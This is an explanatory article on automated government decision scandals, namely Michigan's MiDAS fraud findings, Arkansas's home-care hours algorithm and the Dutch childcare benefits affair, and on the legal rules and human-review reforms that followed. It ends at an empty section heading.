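# Automated government decision scandals and the human-review reforms that followed

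## Why official decisions were expected to have a human decision-maker

Governments decide every day who receives a benefit, how much it is worth and who must pay money back. An automated decision is an official decision that a computer system makes, or largely determines, under rules or a model set in advance. Between 2013 and 2026, several such systems wronged people on a large scale. They led to false accusations of unemployment fraud in Michigan, ruinous demands to repay childcare benefits in the Netherlands, and the unlawful welfare debts known as Robodebt in Australia. Much of the reform that followed relied on human review, which here means any check by an official of an automated result, before or after it takes effect.

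Most of the software was simple. Most automation in Australia's federal government runs on rules-based systems, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). These systems apply fixed instructions and calculations, such as a formula for a payment rate, and do not learn patterns from data. The British Post Office Horizon affair concerned trust in computer records rather than automated decisions. Prosecutors treated shortfalls in a faulty accounting system as proof of theft by branch managers.

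### The official who holds the power

In Australian federal law, an administrative decision is, broadly, one that affects an individual and settles the matter. The High Court said in a 1990 broadcasting case that it must be "final or operative and determinative". Granting a licence or refusing a claim is a decision, but a conclusion an official reaches along the way generally is not. When a program only calculates a person's income, that calculation is therefore a step towards a decision, even if nothing else in the file affects the outcome. The Attorney-General's Department accepts that some automated steps affect the result so much that they may need the same safeguards as the decision itself.

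A statute gives the power to decide to a minister or to the Secretary, the official who heads an Australian government department. No Secretary can look at every claim, so the Secretary delegates the power in writing to more junior officers. In his speech *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making*, McMillan (2007), then Commonwealth Ombudsman (the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies), described decision-making by individual officers as a feature of nearly all statutory schemes. The officer makes the decision, explains it in a statement of reasons, and is responsible for meeting the legal requirements, which include giving a fair hearing and considering every relevant matter.

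Having a human decide matters largely because many statutes leave room for judgement, which lawyers call discretion. A law might provide that the Secretary "may" act, or that a licence holder must be a "fit and proper person". Two careful officers can weigh the same facts differently and both stay within the law. Discretion also lets an officer spare someone an unjust result that the general rule would produce.

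### When the computer's output counts as the official's decision

A power that a parliament gave to an officer does not obviously extend to a machine. The 2019 edition of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for agencies, *Automated Decision-making*, states that a computer's authority to decide is beyond doubt only where legislation specifically provides it. The Australian parliament had provided that authority for welfare payments in 2001, when it added section 6A to the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999*.

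The section allows the Secretary to arrange for computer programs to operate, under the Secretary's control, for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. A decision made by such a program "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary" (quoted in full in Jobberns and Guihot, 2024, *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*).

That second sentence gives the output legal force, so it can grant, refuse or cut a payment directly. The person affected can seek review as if the Secretary had made the decision, and the Secretary is answerable for the result even if nobody in the department has seen it. Without that sentence, the safe course for an agency is to have an officer adopt the output as his or her own decision.

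Neither sentence requires an officer to look at anything or separates arithmetic from judgement. Jobberns and Guihot read the clause as covering both discretionary and non-discretionary decisions. The government described a much narrower use to parliament, in which a program would automatically deduct instalments from the payments of people who already owed a debt. Jobberns and Guihot found 35 federal Acts with such clauses, most of which had passed with little or no debate. The Attorney-General's Department later counted 46.

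Britain had taken a similar step in its Social Security Act 1998. The section headed *Use of computers* lets a computer make benefit decisions so long as an officer is responsible for its operation, which is different from being responsible for each result. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) still requires departments that want a bill drafted to nominate who bears ultimate responsibility for an automated decision, usually a minister or the head of the agency. It also refers to clauses that let a person replace the computer's decision with a new one. Section 6A contains no such clause, so anyone who wants a welfare decision changed has to rely on the general rules of review.

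### Three designs

An automated system can decide alone, select people for a human to examine, or calculate a result that a human issues. Each design allows a human check at a different point.

Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making* describes how a computer can award the Winter Heating Payment without a human decision-maker. The computer checks the criteria and makes the award if a person meets them. Anyone who does not meet them gets no automatic award but can apply manually, and case workers handle those applications. This arrangement favours claimants, because the computer can grant the payment alone but people it does not pay can still reach a human being. A system that raises debts alone puts people at a disadvantage, because its mistakes reach them before any official has seen them.

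Systems that select people for investigation often use a risk score, a number assigned to each person or claim. An official then investigates the selected cases and decides them, so the decisions are formally human. But the official starts with a file that software has already marked as suspicious, and doesn't see the cases it passed over for comparison.

The Attorney-General's Department lists several ways a human can issue a result that a computer helped produce. In one, the computer only extracts data and the officer does all the analysis. In another, the computer recommends a decision and the officer signs it after little or no analysis. In a third, the officer types in data, the computer generates a pre-filled decision letter, and the officer reviews and signs it. All of these have a human decision-maker in law, but how much the human contributes varies. By 2007, McMillan had seen enough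 complaints to be wary, and he observed that officers tend to believe the answer an IT system delivers. If the screen shows that no letter arrived from a claimant, the officer will often trust the screen, even though someone may have entered the data wrongly.

Human review is nominal when it exists on paper but cannot, or in practice does not, change results. Whether an official can change a result that looks wrong depends largely on the powers they have. Override lets the official replace the system's result with their own decision, while input correction lets them change only the data, after which the system produces a new result. An official with only input correction can fix a wrong date of birth, but can do nothing about a faulty formula or a claimant whose situation the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

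### Review after the decision

A person who disagrees with an agency's decision can ask for an internal review, in which another official of the same agency reconsiders it. In Australian welfare law, a person applies for this review under section 129 of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, and the Secretary can also reopen a decision without an application.

Merits review, the fullest form of override, takes a case to an independent tribunal outside the agency, which in Australia is the Administrative Review Tribunal. The tribunal takes the official's place, reconsiders the facts, law and policy, and reaches the "correct and preferable" decision, which means a lawful one and, where the law permits several, the best of them. The classic account is *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) by the Administrative Review Council, which then advised the Attorney-General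 on administrative law.

Judicial review is narrower, because a court examines whether a decision was lawful, for instance whether the statute authorised it, and not whether it was the best one. A claimant who wins often gets only a fresh decision from the same agency.

Automated decisions fit awkwardly into the system of merits review. Where a statute requires a fixed result once certain facts exist, the Administrative Review Council thought there was nothing for merits review to decide unless the parties disagreed about those facts, and then the tribunal could settle only the facts. That limited review is still useful for a calculated debt, because the dispute is often about how much the person earned. The Council also thought that decisions relating to investigations should be excluded from merits review, because challenges could jeopardise the investigation. On that view, a person selected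 for investigation because of a risk score can contest the investigator's conclusions but not the selection.

All three kinds of review normally start with the person affected, who has to notice the error, find out that a remedy exists and apply for it, often without knowing how the agency calculated its figure. Delay can cost the claimant money. In *McColl-Schembri and Secretary, Department of Education, Employment and Workplace Relations*, a tribunal ruling on a youth disability supplement, Perton (2012) treated the applicant's reason for missing a 13-week limit as irrelevant to how far back the payment could go. Under sections 131 and 145 of the 1999 Act, the Secretary "may" continue a payment during a review, so claimants depend on the Secretary's discretion when they are shortest of money. The Attorney-General's Department concludes from Robodebt that considerable harm can occur before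 merits review or judicial review stops unlawful action.

### Early rules that a person must decide

Some legislators had tried to involve a person earlier in the process. France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing any decision that assessed human conduct on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. Administrative bodies and private parties could use such processing in such decisions, but not as the sole basis. The law also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

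The European Union's 1995 data protection directive extended the idea to all member states. Its Article 15 gave every person the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects that was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The article allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised, provided that safeguards protected the person's legitimate interests. The current European rule on automated decisions developed from this article.

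The article's wording limited its reach in two ways. It covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency could arguably avoid the prohibition by adding a human signature, however little the signatory did. It also covered only the evaluation of personal aspects. A program that merely subtracts one sum from another may not be doing that, so a simple debt calculation could fall outside the article whether or not the result was correct.

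Australia's early rule was advice from the Administrative Review Council, whose *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making* (2004) set out 27 best practice principles. In McMillan's summary, these rested on lawfulness, procedural fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency. As the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) restates it, the Council's view was that a system that makes decisions, rather than helping an officer make them, is generally suitable only where no discretion is involved. An officer with discretion has to consider the case at hand, whereas a program applies criteria fixed beforehand. Coding the discretion therefore restricts it in advance, which lawyers call fettering and which can make the decision invalid. The program may also give weight to something irrelevant or leave out something relevant.

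The National Welfare Rights Network wanted to go further. Bajkowski, in *Government review finds humans better experts than software*, quotes its objection that no logic tree can cover every possibility in a discretionary decision, and that rule-based systems were therefore "not appropriate in administrative decision making". The Council did not accept this, and the scale of the work helps explain why. Centrelink, the welfare agency, carried out 4,402,527 reviews of eligibility and entitlement in the 2003 financial year. At the Department of Veterans' Affairs, a claims system guided staff through more than 2,000 pages of legislation, a volume of rules with which software can make fewer mistakes than people. McMillan reports the department's estimate that 30% fewer officers were deciding 30% more claims.

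The Council's warning came three years after section 6A, which already covered every decision the Secretary could make, and the Council's best practice principles could not amend that section. The courts have not settled whether a human must exercise every discretion personally. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman advised agencies to avoid automating discretions until they have independent external legal advice.

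### What gives a reviewer real authority

The European rules turned on whether a human took part, and the Australian principles on what sort of question the machine settled. Neither is a good measure of what the human can actually do. A reviewer has real authority over an automated result if five conditions hold:

- the reviewer has the legal power to override the result;
- the reviewer can see the reasons for it;
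- the reviewer has the time and the competence to examine it;
- the reviewer does not pay a penalty for disagreeing;
- the reviewer acts before the harm is done.

McMillan wanted every system to keep a plain-English audit trail of each step towards the decision. The Council had already pointed out in 2004 that officers who rely on a system can lose the skill to question it.

A hypothetical claim shows how the conditions work. Ana cleans offices and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $300. One fortnight she earns $700, so her benefit falls by $200 and she correctly receives $400. But her employer has reported the wage twice, under two spellings of the company's name. The system counts both reports as earnings, for a total of $1,400, calculates that she should have received $50, and produces a letter demanding $350 back. An official called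 Tom has to approve the letter.

If Tom can change the earnings figure, he can help Ana by correcting the input. If the fault lay in the program, for example if it wrongly denied the $300 allowance to anyone with two employers, he would need the power to override its decision. If his screen shows only the total of $1,400, he has no reason to doubt it, whereas two identical entries of $700 would make most people look again. With ninety seconds for each letter, or no training in payroll records, he may assume the two entries are for two jobs. If his manager counts every letter he holds back against his weekly target, he will probably learn to hold back very few. And if the system started taking instalments out of Ana's benefit on the day it raised the debt, she will still have missed her rent even if Tom corrects the error a month later. She could have applied for internal review in the meantime,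 but she would have had to find the double entry herself, from a letter that gave only the total.

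## Early failures in Michigan and Arkansas, 2013 to 2018

Michigan sent out thousands of fraud accusations that no official had approved. On 1 October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could determine that a claimant had committed fraud and impose a penalty by itself. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup until 7 August 2015, on cases dating back as far as 2007. In 2016, Arkansas introduced an algorithm to set hours of home care. A nurse still saw each person but no longer decided how much care that person would get.

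Michigan wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The system cost $52 million. Bridge Michigan (2021) reports that it was meant to save money partly by removing human review from the claims process.

### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

People in Michigan have to report what they earn from work while claiming unemployment benefits, and employers report wages separately. MiDAS compared the two records, which can differ for innocent reasons. Northern Express describes a part-time worker named Martin who was paid every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures did not match, and MiDAS recorded fraud without human review. It took Martin a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of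 the claim against her only at the end.

Other mismatches arose because the agency sometimes averaged the wages an employer reported for a quarter across all of its weeks. Suppose a worker earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other seven, truthfully reporting no earnings. The average is $600 a week, so the worker appears to have earned $600 in each week of unemployment.

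A mismatch could trigger an automatic questionnaire. Claimants in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) alleged that it did not explain why the agency suspected them. They also alleged that the agency sent it only to their accounts on its website, with no letter or email to alert them, and that people who had found work and stopped claiming had little reason to log in. The Michigan Supreme Court had to accept these allegations as true at that stage of the case. In a separate federal lawsuit, claimants alleged that they had ten days to reply and that, if they did not, the program recorded that they had deceived the agency on purpose.

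Lawyers call this a reversed burden of proof because the citizen must disprove a debt or fraud that the agency has not established. Someone who misunderstands a form may have to repay money, but fraud requires intent to mislead, and a mismatch between two numbers cannot show intent.

A finding of fraud also let Michigan add the highest penalty in the country, up to four times the alleged overpayment. Someone accused of receiving $1,000 too much could face a demand for $5,000 before interest. The agency could then take the money from wages and tax refunds, and refer people for prosecution if they did not pay. Steve Gray, a law professor who had raised the problem with the US Department of Labor, told Michigan Public (2015) that one claimant might get five or six notices of ineligibility and then a separate finding of fraud for each.

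Even people who answered in time could lose money. Grant Bauserman collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had been ineligible, had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested promptly through the agency's website. The agency forwarded the protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, with the protest still undecided, the agency took his tax refund. In September it finally considered the information he had submitted, accepted that he had been eligible and declared its earlier decisions "null and void".

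Teddy Broe did not protest at first, because the notices went to an online account he no longer used. He appealed by letter in April 2015. The agency took his tax refunds in May. It first rejected his appeal as late, then ruled in his favour in November. Both men got their money back.

### What the case reviews found

Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, pressed the state to recheck the fraud findings. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, and the state found that 93% of those it rechecked first were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state rechecked 22,427 cases.

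The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published its final results that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It had reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. MiDAS alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. MiDAS had opened the other 22,589 and referred them to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. In total, it reversed roughly 44,000 findings. Appeals had already resolved another 4,955 cases. The whole group consisted of 49,910 people, some with more than one case, and the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

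Findings that an investigator had handled were still wrong 44% of the time, compared with 85% for the rest. The cases that reached investigators may have been different from the start, so the gap does not show how much the investigators helped. Both figures come from the agency's review of its own work.

An interim count suggests that staff had missed many errors. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 cases in which staff had originally had some involvement and overturned 6,872 of them, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, or nearly 5,000 cases, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages, and the doubtful average stood despite staff involvement.

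But most reversals across the whole review involved claimants who had received benefits they were not entitled to without intending to commit fraud. Many of these people did owe something, and the error was in the finding of intent, on which the penalty depended. The 85% therefore does not measure the share of debts that were imaginary. The Ford School's figure of about 40,000 people wrongly accused may also be inaccurate, because the review counted reversed cases rather than people.

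### Bauserman and the new procedure

The agency stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases in August 2015, after which only trained staff could make a finding of fraud. In early 2017 it settled the federal lawsuit with an agreement that codified its new practices, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency also reassigned its director, set up an investigations division and began rewriting its letters. It kept MiDAS, and Bridge Michigan found that the system was still delaying payments during the Covid-19 pandemic.

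The new procedure let a person reject cases the program flagged as suspicious. It is less certain that the person would do so, since many earlier findings had been wrong even after referral to an investigator.

Compensation took much longer. Bauserman sued on 9 September 2015, three weeks before the agency cleared him, arguing that it had taken his property without due process (proper notice and a chance to be heard). An appeals court dismissed the case in 2017 because he had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court revived it in 2019, ruling that the time limit ran from the day the agency took the money, not the day it issued the notice. Otherwise someone like Broe, who had not seen his notice, could have lost the right to sue before he knew about the debt.

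In July 2022 the same court decided that people can claim damages from the state for a breach of their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports the vote as four to three. The agency had argued that the ordinary appeals process was an adequate remedy. The majority disagreed because the plaintiffs were challenging the use of MiDAS to take their property without a hearing, rather than disputing a benefits decision. Justice Viviano, in dissent, thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages.

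The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. The state later settled for $20 million, after the claimants had waited nearly nine years for compensation.

### Arkansas takes the decision from the nurse

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for home care in Arkansas through a scheme called ARChoices. In 2018 the scheme served about 8,800 people, all disabled or frail enough to qualify for a nursing home. For about 17 years, nurses had used their discretion to set the weekly hours of help with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating, according to a case summary by Midpage (2017).

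The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* describes a two-stage change. In 2013 the department introduced an electronic assessment, ArPath, to determine only whether a person was eligible. In January 2016 it added a method called Resource Utilization Groups, which used the same assessment to set the person's hours as well. The federal government had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool.

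A nurse still visited and asked the questions. The program then ran about 60 of the answers through a kind of flowchart, which put the person in a group with a set allotment of hours. The system was rules-based and took up about 20 pages when printed. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that most recipients could now get no more than 40 hours a week unless they met special criteria, such as needing a breathing machine or a feeding tube. The earlier limits were 48 hours for older people and 56 for younger ones.

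Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours of home care a week. An aide helped her out of bed in the morning, came back at lunch and again in the evening to put her to bed. In 2016 an assessor asked the familiar questions, typed in the answers and told Dobbs that she would now get 32 hours, although her condition had not improved. She pleaded with the assessor, who replied that this was what the computer was showing, according to a press report kept by the AI Incident Database.

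The department argued that the nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and that the new assessment was more objective. It also pointed out that many people's hours had gone up. The argument has some merit, but a formula treats people consistently only if the assessment answers it uses are consistent. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, found people whose scores had changed widely between assessments although their condition had not. One assessor had recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Brant Fries, whose organisation interRAI designed the assessment instrument, replied that studies suggest such inconsistencies are rare.

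### Errors that came out in court

De Liban filed a federal lawsuit in May 2016 for two recipients, Bradley Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs. Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that the new method had cut Ledgerwood from 56 hours a week to 32 and Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, from 46 to 35. Ledgerwood soon left the case because a hearing officer had overturned his cut, finding that the department had not adequately explained it in writing.

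At the trial that October, De Liban asked Fries to use Jacobs's assessment to work out which group she belonged in. Fries went through her numbers, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the department had been using the wrong calculation and said it would restore her hours. The software company had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. Fries later reported that the omission had disadvantaged about 19% of recipients, though he did not regard it as an error. A separate fault in the coding of cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

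Internal review had been little help. At one point before the ruling, nine of the 196 people who had appealed had won, mostly Legal Aid clients who made procedural arguments. An appeal cannot easily expose a faulty formula if the people hearing it do not understand the formula. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, the director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm. When officials learned of the cerebral palsy fault, some suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had waived their right to contest it.

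In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), decided eleven days before Jacobs died, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas upheld her complaint about the notice she had received. It dismissed her claim that the department lacked ascertainable standards, meaning standards a person could find out, so the department could cut her hours once it had explained why.

In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43% and that the department had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. Judge Wendell Griffen issued a temporary order protecting the seven from cuts, which the state's Supreme Court upheld that November (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*). On 14 May 2018 Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the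 rule properly, because the public notice had failed to describe the nature and significance of the change. He did not rule that the hours were wrong, or that a nurse must be able to alter them.

The department could fix that defect by following the proper procedure. It first tried an emergency rule, but Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt of court. The department then published the rule, invited comments and held five public hearings, and Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October 2018, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in April 2019.

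Legal Aid had proposed letting nurses set the hours again while the case continued. George Failla, a federal Medicaid official, ruled this out in June 2018, writing that the state "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". De Liban replied that federal regulations did not require an algorithm and that the state had slanted its question to Failla. Without either the algorithm or nurse discretion, the department stopped processing many cases. By October almost 2,400 people were waiting for a decision on their applications.

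In January 2019 Arkansas switched to another assessment, in which a contractor's nurse asks the questions and an algorithm again sorts people into tiers. Under the new assessment, 30% of the people in the programme were found ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice. Recipients soon sued over the timing of the cuts. In *Elder v. Putnam* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021), Jacqueline Dearmore alleged that she had appealed within the ten days allowed and asked to keep her care until the hearing. The department still cut her care from 143 hours a month to 103, and restored the hours three months later, after she had gone to court.

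### An absent reviewer and a powerless one

When MiDAS decided a case alone, no official reviewed it or considered the claimant's side unless the claimant protested, and by then the agency might already have taken the claimant's tax refund. The reviewer in Arkansas was a nurse who, unlike Michigan's investigators, was trained to judge a person's needs and saw them at first hand. But the nurse could not override the system's decision.

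The nurse controlled the answers that went into the program, which is close to input correction. But if accurate answers produced too few hours, the nurse could raise the hours only by entering false ones, and would have had to guess which of the many questions affected the total.

Michigan responded by putting staff back in charge of fraud findings. Arkansas gave recipients lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment. This made a cut easier to understand, but the nurse still could not reverse it. Fries had advised letting people make some adjustments to the results, and he said Arkansas officials did not listen. Australia later used the Arkansas design in its aged care tool.

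## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, 2005 to 2019

When software flagged an application for childcare benefit as risky, an official at the Dutch tax administration examined it and could approve it, a power that the Arkansas nurses lacked. The tax administration still treated thousands of honest parents as fraudsters and reclaimed a whole year's benefit, sometimes several years' worth, over small errors in their paperwork. Software chose some of the people whom officials checked, but the amount those people lost depended on officials' strict reading of the law, which judges upheld.

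### A benefit paid first and checked later

Since 2005 the Dutch government has reimbursed parents who work or study for part of the cost of registered childcare. The share depends on income, ranging from 33.3% for high-income households to up to 96% for low-income ones, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Parents must pay the rest themselves to receive any of the benefit. They are also responsible for the accuracy of the application, even if they trusted a childminding agency to handle it.

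The benefits department of the tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance, based on estimates of the parent's income and childcare hours for the year. After the year ends, it calculates the final amount and reclaims any excess. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, the department's computer systems were so poor until 2011 that it could check claims only in retrospect, sometimes five years after awarding the benefit. By then a parent might have to find contracts and payment records for a child who had since started school.

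The Council of State advises on bills, and its judicial division is the highest court for benefit disputes. In 2004 its advisers recommended a hardship clause that would let the department depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet declined, arguing in effect that the department handled so many payments that it had to work like a machine, and that exceptions would get in the way. An amendment in parliament with a similar clause never came to a vote. The law that took effect in 2005 therefore gave officials no general power to override unjust results.

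### All or nothing

The Childcare Act did not explicitly require the department to refuse the whole benefit to a parent who had met most of the conditions. In 2009, the department was investigating several childminding agencies that offered parents "free" childcare, including De Appelbloesem. It asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the benefit at zero for parents who had not paid their contribution. The State Advocate recommended reducing the benefit and assessing each case individually, but also said a case could be made for the strict approach. The department chose the strict approach without putting the choice to ministers, and looked to the courts to confirm it. It later treated missing signatures and other administrative errors in the same way.

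Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000. A parent on a low income receives €9,000 of this in advance and must contribute the other €1,000. She pays the childminder in full but cannot prove the last €300, which she paid in cash. Under the all-or-nothing rule, her entitlement for the year is therefore zero, and she must repay the whole €9,000. If the department had based the benefit on the costs she could prove, she would have been entitled to 90% of €9,700, or €8,730, and would have had to repay €270.

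The rule hit poorer parents hardest because they had received the most. A high-income parent with the same childcare bill and the same missing €300 would have had to repay about €3,300. In both cases, the parent had already spent the money on childcare.

### The fraud drive

Dutch governments had promised tougher action on benefit fraud since 2010. In spring 2013, the media exposed the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang used fake addresses to collect benefits in the names of people it had brought from Bulgaria. According to the Dutch House of Representatives, the case involved housing and healthcare benefits, but the response extended to childcare benefits too. Frans Weekers, the state secretary (a junior minister) in charge of the tax administration, visited the benefits department and told staff that enough was enough. He warned parliament that stricter checks could affect law-abiding people,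 for example by delaying their payments.

In June 2013 the cabinet set up an anti-fraud committee of ministers under Prime Minister Mark Rutte. In a letter to parliament that autumn, the committee distinguished deliberate fraud from honest mistakes and called for proportionate action. The department's own campaign was already at full intensity, and the committee had almost no influence on it. Rutte later acknowledged that the committee's emphasis on fraud may have made officials feel they could cross boundaries.

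The department also had a financial reason to find errors. It received €25 million a year for extra checks on benefits and had to recoup that amount by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. The arrangement paid for about 100 full-time posts from April 2014. Staff called it the fraud business case, although Gerard Blankestijn, then the director of benefits, testified that the savings came from regular work, such as rejecting incorrect applications. Overlooking a missing signature would therefore have made the target slightly harder to reach.

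### Stopping payments by the group

In August 2013 senior tax officials set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a joint team to pursue "facilitators", people who organise fraud for others. In childcare the team mostly investigated agencies and childcare centres. It could not stop benefits itself, so it sent its findings to the benefits department. The investigations hardly ever led to criminal proceedings against an agency, but the agency's customers often lost their benefits.

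Until mid-2016 the department extensively used what it called a soft stop. It announced that benefits would end on a future date for everyone who used a suspect agency, and gave each parent until then to prove that they were entitled to the money. This reversed the burden of proof, as in Michigan, but Dutch officials imposed it on whole groups. They demanded many documents, and in 2013 the department's managers decided not to send reminders when any were missing.

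Senior officials knew the method would catch innocent people. In February 2014 Hans Blokpoel, the managing director of the tax administration, described the people in CAF cases as 80% bad and 20% good. He later testified that he had no particular evidence for the percentages and had meant them as a warning. Peter Veld, the director general, accepted the approach anyway. That month the anti-fraud managers also lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit from serious doubt to reasonable doubt. The CAF team's weekly reports contained phrases such as "Licence to disturb".

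The case known as CAF 11 concerned a childminding agency called Dadim. The municipal health service reported concerns about the agency twice in 2011. The CAF team visited sixteen childminders in late 2013, and on 10 April 2014 the benefits department decided to stop payments to around 302 parents. The order form gave little or no reason, and the official who issued the order also worked for the CAF team. The team checked Dadim's records only in late May. After talks with fiscal investigators and prosecutors, it concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the agency. The department still treated the parents as potential fraudsters, and its most senior officials did not recognise that this was wrong until June 2019.

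The Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare policy, approved a similar plan in 2014. It wanted to drive poor-quality childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping the benefits of parents with errors in their records. The planners knew that about 80% of agencies had no timesheets, so they could be sure the checks would find errors. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister, said he had not realised that the plan would work through repayment demands to parents, although the project documents mentioned them explicitly.

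### The risk model

The department also checked individual applications, which it selected using software. The most detailed account is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The department had used a "risk classification model" since 2013. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, whereas the Arkansas formula was rules-based. Each new round of training could add or remove indicators.

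The model compared each month's new and amended applications with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare location. Each indicator carried points, and the total became a risk score between 0 and 1. An application needed points on several indicators to score highly. One employee said that caseworkers received the 100 applications with the highest scores. The department said instead that caseworkers in principle checked everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below it. Most other applications became formal awards without official review.

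One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The model treated people with a second nationality as Dutch and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Being foreign raised the score, though not enough by itself to trigger a check. The tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013, and surviving documents confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. The department then dropped it because it no longer helped predict errors.

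Nationality is relevant to the benefit because a foreign parent must live in the country lawfully to qualify, but the indicator did not measure lawful residence. A German parent registered with a Dutch municipality met the residence condition and still got a higher score than a Dutch neighbour with an otherwise identical application. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that an indicator combining nationality with residence status would have been more accurate and less intrusive. It ruled that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

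The authority found insufficient proof of racial discrimination because it saw no sign that the department had intended or could have foreseen a distinction by race or ethnic origin. Amnesty International calls the practice racial profiling. It argues that nationality is part of ethnicity and that the indicator was based on an assumption that foreigners were more likely to cheat. Both accept that the model gave non-Dutch applicants higher scores, but they disagree about how closely the law should tie nationality to ethnicity.

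The tax administration confirmed in writing that an official who received a flagged application could not see which indicators had produced its score. The official could look through the data, phone the parent or ask for documents, and the department could withhold the new payment in the meantime. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens held that the European restriction on solely automated decisions did not apply to flagged applications because a person assessed them, and it did not require that person to know why an application had been flagged.

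Officials also searched by nationality without using the model. Amnesty International reports that after a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they looked up all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. In an internal summary, they found no connection between nationality and misuse of the benefit and suggested that location was a more likely explanation. In another case, they looked up every Bulgarian who had applied for childcare benefit within a seven-month period.

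The model and the CAF team were partly connected. The tax administration told the data protection authority that the model never selected CAF cases, but that the team sometimes looked up the scores of an agency's customers to see whether many were high. CAF files could also feed into the model, because the anti-fraud managers decided in February 2014 to add them to the sources for risk selection. If the department counted parents from those files as examples of incorrect applications, it would have trained the model on its officials' suspicions as well as on real errors.

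### The label that barred a payment plan

A parent who owed money could normally ask for a personal payment plan. The tax administration based the instalments on what the parent could afford and stopped asking for payments after two years. It could deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax refunds for another three years.

It refused such a plan if it thought the debt was probably the result of intent or gross negligence. The parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. For the parent in the example above, that meant €375 a month. If she fell behind, the tax administration could seize her car or force the sale of her home. There was generally no time limit on collecting the debt, and the label could also exclude her from debt counselling.

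Two internal memoranda from late 2019 stated that the tax administration had used the label to reject around two thirds of requests for a personal plan. In many cases no second official had taken part in the decision. A common reason for applying the label was that the parent had reported the end of childcare late, which is weak evidence of an intent to cheat. The memoranda acknowledged that officials often applied the label to the people with the largest debts and the lowest incomes.

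In February 2016 an official proposed applying the label by default, without any check, to parents who had to repay more than €3,000. The aim was to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. The Dutch House of Representatives could not establish what became of the proposal, but Amnesty International describes the threshold as actual practice. If the tax administration did use the threshold, it would have presumed that the parent with €300 missing was a fraudster, because the first rule had already raised her debt to €9,000.

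### Caseworkers, objections and the Palmen memo

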